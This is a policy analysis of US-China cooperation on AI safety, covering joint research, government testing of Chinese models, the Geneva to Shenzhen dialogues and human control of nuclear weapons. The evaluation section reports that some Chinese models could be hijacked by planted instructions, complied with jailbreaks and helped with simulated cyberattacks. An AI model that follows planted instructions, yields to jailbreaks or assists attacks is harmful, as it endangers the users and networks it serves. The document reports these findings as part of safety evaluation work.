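A second meeting followed on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. Staff from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei contributed, although none of these companies appears in the 2025 list. This is a change from the secret Geneva meetings of 2023, which ByteDance and other large Chinese companies did not join. Bengio and colleagues added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because preventive measures had not stopped a growing number of incidents. Their companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles and compares rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union.

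The two documents list priorities, and agreeing that somebody should study a problem is much easier than studying it together. Bengio and colleagues are also rather optimistic about the risks of sharing. They write that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what is learned often serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost", and they include some risk evaluations among the promising subjects. Bucknall and colleagues rated evaluations as one of the harder areas. Both can be right, since sharing a test for false statements reveals much less than sharing a test for cyberattacks.

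Official support is thinner, especially on the American side. Staff from the safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea contributed in both years, and two people from the state-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology did so in 2026. No contributor in either year is listed as affiliated with a US federal agency. The closest the two governments came to backing joint work was probably the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI of May 2024, to which 30 countries contributed, including the United States and China. It reviewed existing research and involved no new experiments.

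Beijing announced the leaders' agreement to hold the government dialogue while the second Singapore meeting was still going on, so the timing is not evidence that the Singapore meetings led to the dialogue. The 2025 meeting may have helped make the subject respectable, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

### Testing Chinese models without China

Washington has put more official effort into testing Chinese models on its own than into joint research. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for federal testing of foreign systems, as CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* explains. The Commerce Department's testing center, then called CAISI, took on the work. Because many Chinese models have open weights, the center can often test them without asking anyone in China.

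CAISI published its first large evaluation in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The security differences were much larger. GovConExec reported that agents running on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as those running on American models to be hijacked by malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they read. DeepSeek's models also complied with 94% of harmful requests that used a common jailbreak (a way around safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models.

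In a later evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found heavy censorship in the model's Chinese answers but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. A tester who worked only in English would have missed most of it. Bucknall and colleagues see multilingual testing as one of the more useful subjects for cooperation because it takes people who know the language and the culture.

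In April 2026 the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks were not public, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained on them. CAISI (2026) combined the results with a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

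p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task therefore has a 50% chance of solving it. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were thus more than 12 times DeepSeek's. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind.

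The average hides large differences between fields. DeepSeek's model nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solved only 32% of the difficult cybersecurity tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. DeepSeek's model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare the two.

Others have measured a smaller gap. DeepSeek put its own lag at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda, and pointed to an independent index on which the gap between the two countries has stayed fairly constant. In CAISI's defence, it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and published the price comparison that favoured DeepSeek. But outsiders cannot check its private tests, so a Chinese official has little reason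 to trust them.

In July 2026 the center and Britain's AI Security Institute tested how well another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, could carry out cyberattacks. One test was a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed the whole path in one of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, while Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with the attacks.

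The two institutes published these findings on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the deadline it had set for releasing the weights. Testing without Chinese help can be quick enough to give a warning, but the testers had no way to delay the release. The simulated network had no defenders, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-protected company.

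China cannot simply do the same in return. The institutes tested the closed American models with their safeguards switched off. This shows the most a model can do, but it requires the developer's help. A Chinese institute would presumably be able to test only the public versions.

Testing also takes place in a hostile political climate. In a report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later paid to remove it. The committee warned that Chinese models may behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Better tests might show whether they do, but lawmakers who share the committee's view are unlikely to be reassured by a test that a Chinese institute helped to design.

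### What an exchange of testing methods would involve

Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods that would cover "best practices", according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). The phrase could mean anything from a list of published papers to a shared laboratory.

The easiest version of joint research would be to exchange definitions, reporting forms and general descriptions of how each side designs a test. By Bucknall and colleagues' ratings, this is mostly work on protocols and carries little danger for either side. It would also give officials a reason to agree on what counts as a dangerous ability.

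The institutes could then run the same public benchmark on the same open-weight model and compare their scores. To check its setup, CAISI has already repeated DeepSeek's own test of V4 Pro on a public set of difficult science questions, and it reproduced the company's result. On a well-known software benchmark, however, CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other testers'. CAISI thinks the likely reasons are differences in the instructions to the model, the software around it and the amount of text it may process. Two honest teams can therefore get different results, and it would be better for the institutes to discover this on a harmless benchmark than during a crisis.

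Private tests for cyber or biological abilities would be harder, and the partners would probably share only their conclusions. Access to each other's unreleased models would be harder still. American and British institutes have tested an OpenAI model together before its release, but their countries are allies. A Chinese tester with similar access might learn how to copy or attack the model, and an American tester in China would raise the same concern.

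### The law and other obstacles

The natural legal framework for joint research would be the 1979 science and technology agreement, one of the first the two governments signed after establishing diplomatic relations. According to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, it led to advances in health and environmental technology and encouraged universities and laboratories to cooperate outside government programmes. The governments usually renewed it every five years, but in August 2023 and February 2024 they extended it by only six months each time, the South China Morning Post reported.

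On 13 December 2024 the United States and China renewed their science and technology agreement for five years, counting from 27 August 2024. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that the new version covers only basic research and excludes the development of critical and emerging technologies. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024) lists AI and semiconductors among the exclusions. The permitted subjects include climate, oceanography, geology and the collection of data on influenza and air quality. Influenza data might help doctors spot an engineered virus, but the agreement has no obvious place for testing AI models that could help someone make one.

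The revised science and technology agreement also has rules on the safety of researchers and on equal access to data, and it lets either government leave if the other does not comply, according to Energy Daily. American agencies review projects together before they go ahead. Even so, some Republican lawmakers objected that the Biden administration should have left the decision to Trump, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) argues that China has probably gained more from the agreement over the years, but that the United States can now learn from it in fields where China leads.

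The agreement concerns cooperation between governments, so its exclusion of AI does not stop an American professor from writing a paper with a colleague in Shanghai. It does deprive AI projects of official cover. A lawyer could argue that testing a model differs from developing one, but a cautious agency would probably want a new agreement or a clear instruction from the White House.

University researchers face other rules. Under American export law, giving controlled technical knowledge to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. Published work and most basic research intended for publication are exempt. Before starting a project, researchers may have to check their partners against sanctions lists and their subject against the Commerce Department's list of controlled items. The rules should easily allow a public paper on how to design an uplift study, but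 they might restrict a private meeting about how to get a model to produce the most effective cyberattack it can.

American visa and funding rules also make joint research harder. In 2020 Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they had links to China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which directs civilian technology to the armed forces. A 2021 presidential memorandum told American funding agencies to make researchers disclose their foreign support, and a 2022 law barred members of certain foreign talent programmes from federally funded projects. A young scientist may reasonably decide against working with a Chinese co-author because of the paperwork and suspicion it would bring.

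Chinese law also limits what Chinese laboratories can send to American partners. Under the Data Security Law of 2021 and the rules that followed it, organisations need a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. Records of a biological or cyber test could fall into this category. A Chinese laboratory might be able to describe its method but not to send the results an American partner would need to check it.

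### Whether working together builds trust

The main argument that joint research will lead to high-level agreement is that if scientists learn to trust each other on small projects, their governments would find it easier to agree on large ones. The United States and the Soviet Union tried this for decades, with mixed results.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is the best example in support of the argument. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not ratified it, largely because of doubts that seismic instruments could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In the experiment, each side let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion. In 1990 the governments signed new rules for checking compliance, and the treaty came into force. Bucknall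 and colleagues cite the experiment as cooperation that helped advance arms control.

However, the leaders had agreed on the limit 14 years before the experiment, and Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had already improved relations enough to make it possible. The scientists removed an obstacle to a bargain that their governments had already wanted and struck.

An earlier attempt went worse. In 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and agreed that a network of control posts could detect nuclear tests. Within months, new American data showed that underground explosions were harder to detect than the scientists had thought. Washington wanted to revise the conclusions, and Moscow suspected a trick. The treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests. Joint research can damage trust if politicians rely on a result that scientists later revise, and methods for testing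 AI change much faster than seismology did.

Friendly contact between scientists also failed to prevent some serious breaches. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a health research agreement with the United States and the convention banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Soviet doctors could have worked with Americans in good faith without knowing about it. In 1975 American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit, but Washington cut back scientific exchanges after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

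Some useful cooperation between rivals has required little initial trust. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets. A method for stopping AI models from copying themselves might be suitable for sharing for the same reasons, and its inventors could publish it.

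The 1979 agreement with China fits the more sceptical reading. After 45 years of shared research, the two governments narrowed the agreement because their political relations had worsened. Joint research is therefore more likely to help governments carry out a limit they already want than to persuade them to want one.

It may also be harder to repeat the success of 1988 with AI. The scientists at the test sites were measuring one physical quantity, the energy of an explosion, and both sides understood the unit, the kiloton. An AI model's ability has no such unit, and it varies with the instructions, tools and time that testers give the model. American and Chinese scientists would have to agree on these conditions before they could check each other's results.

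## Government talks from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

The American and Chinese presidents have agreed three times that their governments should talk about AI: at Woodside in November 2023, in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September 2026. The public knows of only two official exchanges that followed, one in Geneva and one in New York. Most of the two sides' agreements so far are about future meetings, not AI systems.

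### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023, a year after their last meeting. In that year, an American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon and the two militaries had hardly spoken. Both leaders wanted to steady the relationship. AI was one of several topics on the agenda, along with fentanyl and the reopening of military channels.

The Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of the most advanced systems. Xi had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative a month earlier, in which China claimed that every country has an equal right to develop AI. He complained to Biden about export controls. Some news outlets had predicted a pledge on AI in autonomous weapons and nuclear command, but neither side announced one.

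The two governments announced a dialogue but described it differently. The White House said the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks. Beijing said the two sides had agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI, and did not tie it to risk. American officials could therefore expect a meeting about safety, while Chinese officials could expect one about AI in general, including chips. The meeting took six months to arrange.

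### Geneva, May 2024

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both specialised in technology and national security. Their counterpart, Yang Tao, ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's science ministry, industry ministry, economic planning commission and Cyberspace Administration took part in supporting roles.

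Beijing put its America desk in charge rather than the officials who usually negotiate on AI. Geopolitechs infers that China saw the talks as a "cooperation pillar" of the wider relationship, as it had seen earlier climate talks. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

The Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, but did not say publicly what misuse they meant. According to Geopolitechs, they probably had surveillance, disinformation and human rights in mind. The Chinese objected strongly to American restrictions on their AI industry, especially on chips. The two sides also disagreed about who should write the rules. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role, whereas the United States avoided words like "rules" and "standards" and spoke of building a global consensus.

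In their readouts, Washington called the discussion "candid and constructive" and Beijing called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Both governments said they wanted to keep talking, but they issued no joint statement, started no project, and set no date for another meeting. This was an acceptable result for a first meeting on such a sensitive subject, and officials on each side learned what the other would complain about.

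### Why there was no second round

Neither government walked out of the talks after Geneva, and when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in August 2024, the two sides agreed to plan a second round. By then Biden had dropped out of the presidential race and his officials had five months left in office. In that time they had one more achievement on AI with China, when Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November and affirmed human control of nuclear weapons.

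Neither government seems to have published a formal explanation of why the second round never took place, so the only explanations come from people on each side. American accounts give two reasons, a badly prepared meeting and then a new president. Ryan Hass complained that the delegations arrived in Geneva with different agendas. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who had urged the incoming Trump team to pick up the dialogue. He found their view "far more laissez-faire" and said they "didn't seem particularly interested".

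The Chinese account starts with the restrictions on chips. Beijing's delegates had told the Americans in Geneva that restrictions and pressure on China's AI industry were unacceptable, but the restrictions stayed. The argument is that a government trying to hold back another country's AI has a weak claim to that country's help in making AI safe.

The change of president fits the dates better than American chip controls do. The controls were already in force when Xi agreed to the dialogue at Woodside and were still in force when China returned to the talks in 2026, so they cannot have ruled out talks entirely. American interest faded when Trump took office in January 2025 and returned shortly before the talks resumed. For the eight months between Geneva and the inauguration, the mismatch between the delegations is probably the better explanation, since neither side left Geneva with unfinished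 work that needed a second meeting.

Officials from the two countries kept talking about AI in 2025, but mainly about who could buy which chips. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* calls the period a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety.

### Beijing, May 2026

The freeze ended because of Claude Mythos, an American model unusually good at finding flaws in software, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, wrote before the Beijing summit that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already found security holes that experts had missed for decades. It expected Chinese models to catch up soon and bring similar risks. Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale, which helps explain why he, as Treasury Secretary, took up the subject.

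*Fears of an AI breakthrough* cites officials who said shared alarm about Mythos led to quiet discussions, before Trump's visit, about reviving talks on an emergency channel. A senior American official said the White House wanted a line for AI like the ones it already had with China in many other areas.

Trump was in China from 13 to 15 May. He told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails with a competitor, but said in the same interview that "we want to have some guardrails", according to a transcript by Geopolitechs. Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He later listed the planned talks on AI protocols among the three most important results of the visit, along with trade and investment, according to AI Safety in China.

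Beijing described the same agreement in broader terms. On 19 May the foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between governments, which the White House had still not formally announced. The ministry's spokesman talked about promoting AI's development as well as improving its governance, and did not mention non-state actors. As at Woodside, the Americans had a particular danger in mind, while the Chinese had agreed to discuss AI more generally.

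Bessent thought meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took eighteen. In July, five anonymous sources told Reuters that the governments were aiming for September, before Xi's visit to Washington, with Bessent leading for the United States. Quartz (2026), summarising the Reuters report, said that China wanted technical rather than political talks and needed another month to decide which ministries to send. In Geneva, by contrast, China had put diplomats in charge. The consultant Paul Triolo expected a modest start, perhaps an agreement on what counts as a frontier model.

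Chinese commentators were suspicious of the American change of position. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and analysts claimed that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, and they expected tighter controls on Chinese AI to follow anyway. American officials, however, were saying that the United States was ahead. Bessent had told CNBC in May that the Chinese were "substantially behind us". Kyle Chan of Brookings said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that this confidence helps because it gives Trump more room to approve talks. If he is right, a Chinese model that matched the best American ones could make Washington less willing to talk, even though it would have more reason to.

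### New York, September 2026

The exchange finally took place on Sunday 20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent led the American team with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reprinted the report by the state news agency, Xinhua. The headline was about AI, but only the last of the report's four sentences discussed it.

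The most concrete outcome of the meeting was an American proposal. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the United States suggested that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI. Since the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, "first" makes sense only if it means the first since Trump returned to office, or the first between the economic teams.

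Neither side has published an agenda for the New York exchange or said how long it lasted, so it is unclear how much time officials spent on AI. The incident channel moved quickly. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials had announced plans for it before the two presidents met in Washington.

### The September texts, clause by clause

In public, Trump played the subject down. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of 24 September he wrote in a post that AI would be a big topic with Xi, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China did too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice. A few hours later, standing next to Trump at the White House, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the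 responsibility to keep AI's development under human control.

The written results went further than Trump's post. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the next day. AI is the seventh of the eight points. The two governments did not sign a joint text on AI, but ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese clauses together.

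| Clause | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
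| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agree to establish one "for AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such clause |

The two governments describe the subject and the channel in such similar words that officials must have worked from a shared draft, or at least compared notes. This is an improvement on Woodside and Beijing, where the two governments described the dialogue differently. Washington accepted "benefits", which suits China's emphasis on development, and Beijing accepted "risks". But they agreed only to "exchange views", which doesn't commit them to anything beyond talking.

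The difference over the name is the most visible but probably matters least for now. The White House applied the new term to "relevant new technologies", according to the Belarusian state news agency BelTA's report *США и Китай договорились создать канал связи по инцидентам с ИИ*. China left the term out of its eight points, and its foreign ministry separately suggested that the two sides discuss the matter further as the technology develops.

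The dates could cause more trouble, because a meeting in October would have satisfied the American text, which said "by November", but not the Chinese one. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments apparently count the New York meeting as an exchange under the new dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) was plainer, referring to the "next round". Counting the New York meeting would explain how the White House could call the dialogue established when China was only agreeing to establish it.

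Neither government said who would lead the dialogue, how often it would meet, what it was supposed to produce, or who would answer a call on the incident channel. The Chinese text adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but it lists this separately and does not connect it to AI.

Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, gave a third version after Xi had gone home. He said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue mechanisms and to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Joint prevention of misuse is a larger promise than an exchange of views, and neither published text includes it in its AI clauses. Wang may have been summarizing a friendly conversation. Still, the United States had complained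 in Geneva about China's misuse of AI, and two years later China's foreign minister described misuse as a shared problem.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent said the next meeting, a summit in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models and best practices for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He also repeated the plan for a direct line about serious incidents.

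The September texts had offered only a general exchange of views on risks and benefits. Bessent went further by naming two domestic practices that officials could prepare to discuss: how each country tests a model before release and how it keeps people in charge.

Bessent told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries and said their interests would not always coincide. Much of the rest of his remarks was about trade. The Straits Times reported that he spoke about two new bodies, a Board of Trade that is to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and a similar Board of Investment.

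No Chinese official appears to have given a list as detailed as the one in the speech. Wang Yi's remarks in September came closest, but he did not mention testing. Bessent's "we expect" therefore does not establish that both governments have agreed to exchange testing methods.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, their third meeting in seven months. Bessent had travelled to China for the meeting. The Chinese readout, carried by Xinhua, has one sentence on AI, placed after trade, drugs, illegal migration and online fraud and before Taiwan. According to that sentence, Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks from AI and keep AI under human control.

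The readout attributes this view to Xi alone. It includes Trump's remarks on Taiwan but no reply from him on AI. According to the readout, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what China calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The readout does not mention guardrails or specify whether the plan will include AI.

At a White House press conference on 20 November, Trump said that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply in the two countries. According to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (2026), Trump also told Fox News that both leaders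 wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but none that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

The two accounts agree only that the countries should do something together about safety. In the Chinese account, Xi asked for communication and coordination, while Trump announced guardrails, a word that usually means limits. Neither account specified which systems the joint work would cover, what developers would have to do or stop doing, who would negotiate, or how anyone would check compliance. A guardrail could be a ban on connecting AI to certain weapons, a shared test before release, or just the incident channel under a new name.

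Bessent offered one possible meaning the same day, saying that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. It is unclear whether Trump meant this understanding or something more.

The remark is still a change from May, when Trump found guardrails hard to reconcile with competition, and from September, when he wanted to leave everything as it was. KJZZ links the shift to domestic pressure from a growing number of technology outages in the United States. The shift may not last. At the APEC summit the same week, Trump had called AI "almost completely good" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are compatible if he objects to rules made by international bodies but not to a bargain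 with Xi, as his wording, "the two of us", suggests. An agreement based on this distinction would be difficult to extend to other countries.

### The November session and the meeting in Miami

China's text called for an exchange in November, and the American text called for one by November. There is no public record of a separate SI Dialogue session that month. Neither the Chinese readout from Shenzhen nor the press reports of Bessent's and Trump's remarks afterwards mention one, and no delegation list or summary is publicly available.

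Officials may still have met in Shenzhen, where Bessent was present, as part of trade talks. The New York exchange in September took place that way, and the public learned little more than that it had happened. The governments may also regard the presidents' own conversation as the promised exchange. Before the summit, press coverage described that conversation as AI safety talks between Trump and Xi, and Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue.

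If the presidents' conversation was the exchange, the dialogue has started poorly. Two leaders with a long agenda cannot compare testing methods, and one sentence in a readout gives their officials little guidance. A separate, unreported session would be somewhat better because the experts would have met, but other countries and the AI companies would not know what the two governments had discussed.

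The next opportunity is the summit of the Group of 20 large economies in Miami in December. The two presidents said in September that they intended to attend each other's summits, and Xi's visit would be their fourth meeting of the year. It is not yet clear whether AI will be on the agenda, or whether officials will have anything on "joint guardrails" for the presidents to approve. A short text that named the negotiators and gave them a deadline would be a reasonable hope. Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

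### What the economic channel changes

Since May 2026 the officials who negotiate tariffs have also been responsible for AI. The main advantage is that they can reach the presidents. Bessent's team proposed a notification mechanism to He Lifeng on a Sunday, and by the following Saturday both governments had announced an incident channel in their leaders' names. The officials who met in Geneva in 2024 were several ranks below a minister, and their governments never arranged a second meeting.

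The economic teams also have other reasons to meet. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the Board of Trade began work in September. Analysts told CBS that such groups mattered even without a breakthrough, because they could keep disputes from escalating. An AI dialogue scheduled alongside tariff talks is less likely to lapse for two years through neglect.

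However, a trade dispute could now derail the AI talks. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and questioned whether he should meet Xi. The economic teams repaired the damage in Kuala Lumpur within weeks. If something similar happened today, the officials responsible for defining an AI incident would also have to save the trade truce, and they would almost certainly put the truce first. In September 2026 the two sides extended the truce by two months beyond its 10 November expiry, so it will run out in January 2027 unless they renew it.

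The record so far is mildly encouraging, since the presidents met in Shenzhen even though the United States had tightened its chip controls three days earlier. The diplomatic channel would not have been safer. China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan, and it suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. Moving the AI talks to the economic teams has exposed them to disputes over tariffs but may have partly shielded them from disputes over Taiwan.

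The officials would be most tempted to trade safety commitments for changes to chip controls. Looser controls were one of Xi's main requests in Washington, according to Roytburg. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby thinks the United States should consider relaxing them in return for an AI safety pact, Domino Theory reported. Such an exchange might secure a commitment that China would not otherwise make. But making cooperation depend on chips would give China a reason to hold back on safety until the controls were relaxed, and to stop cooperating if a later administration tightened them again. A warning about an escaped AI agent is useful to both sides whatever happens to chips, so it would be a mistake to make such warnings part of a chip deal.

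Technical staff have the least secure place in this arrangement. Four specialised Chinese agencies attended the Geneva talks, but reports of the New York talks name only He, Bessent and Greer and mention no official from a body that tests or regulates AI models. Ministers can agree to have a channel without technical staff, but they need them to decide how to compare two tests of a model's ability to attack computers. China's request in July for technical talks suggests that its government knows this.

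Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods, but the American testing center belongs to the Commerce Department, not the Treasury, so he would need the staff of the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The two have disagreed about chip sales to China, though Bessent has since played this down. Beijing has not said which ministries will do the work.

The ministers could keep their access to the presidents and hand the details to a standing group of engineers and regulators, who would keep meeting while the trade teams argued. A list of participants from the next round of the dialogue, if there is one, would show whether the American testing center and the Cyberspace Administration of China are taking part.

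## Keeping humans in charge of nuclear and military decisions

American and Chinese leaders have stated a specific principle about only one extreme harm, a nuclear war started by a machine. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi extended the idea to major military actions. None of them explained what a person must do to be in control, and an army could satisfy the principle while leaving most of the danger in place.

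### The Lima sentence

According to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's version, which appears next to the American one in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, differs only in saying that the presidents "stressed" this need rather than "affirmed" it. The two governments' accounts of their meetings rarely match this closely.

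The American readout adds that both leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Beijing's English text has no such sentence, so the nuclear principle is the only one that both governments clearly endorsed.

That principle covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the satellites that warn of an attack, the software that ranks a leader's options or the network that carries an order to a missile crew. The sentence doesn't mention AI, though both governments put it in a passage about AI. Later accounts sometimes overstate the principle. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes a deal to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Such a deal would forbid several uses that the Lima wording allows.

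### How the two sides got there

In 2023, Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan had proposed a broader version, a global accord under which no AI program could authorise a nuclear strike without a human in the decision loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. The Americans hoped for progress at Woodside that November, but the two sides did not set up formal talks on the subject. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* reports that Sullivan was to keep discussing it with Wang Yi instead.

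Washington also pressed the issue in public in May 2024, when Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said that the United States, Britain and France had committed themselves to human control of nuclear weapons and invited China and Russia to do the same, as reported in New Straits Times' *Declare only humans, not AI, can deploy nuclear weapons* (2024). At the Geneva talks later that month, about nine officials from each side met for seven hours and stressed a shared wish to prevent a computer from triggering a nuclear war, according to The Japan Times (2024). People who attended have since said that the Chinese delegation treated American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical. The two accounts are compatible, because an ordinary software error could set off a nuclear alarm even if AI never escapes human control.

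*China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a negotiation that took more than a year and faced two obstacles. The first was that Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Sullivan has said elsewhere that they see any American limit on a capability as "a trap". The second was that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. Work on the nuclear sentence continued after China suspended arms control talks in July 2024, perhaps because Sullivan and Wang had been handling it separately.

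Biden gave up nothing by accepting the wording in Lima, because US policy already included similar commitments. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of US nuclear policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop". A presidential memorandum of October 2024 also prohibited using AI to get around existing launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024).

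China's reasons are less clear, because Beijing has not explained them. The Lima sentence did not require it to reveal anything about its arsenal, limit its warheads or stop using AI elsewhere in its armed forces. The Communist Party insists on controlling the military, so its leaders do not want to hand their most important decision to software. The narrower wording may also have helped. In September 2024 China had declined to endorse a document in Seoul that called for human control over "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence covered only the decision to use them, and China could negotiate it directly with Washington.

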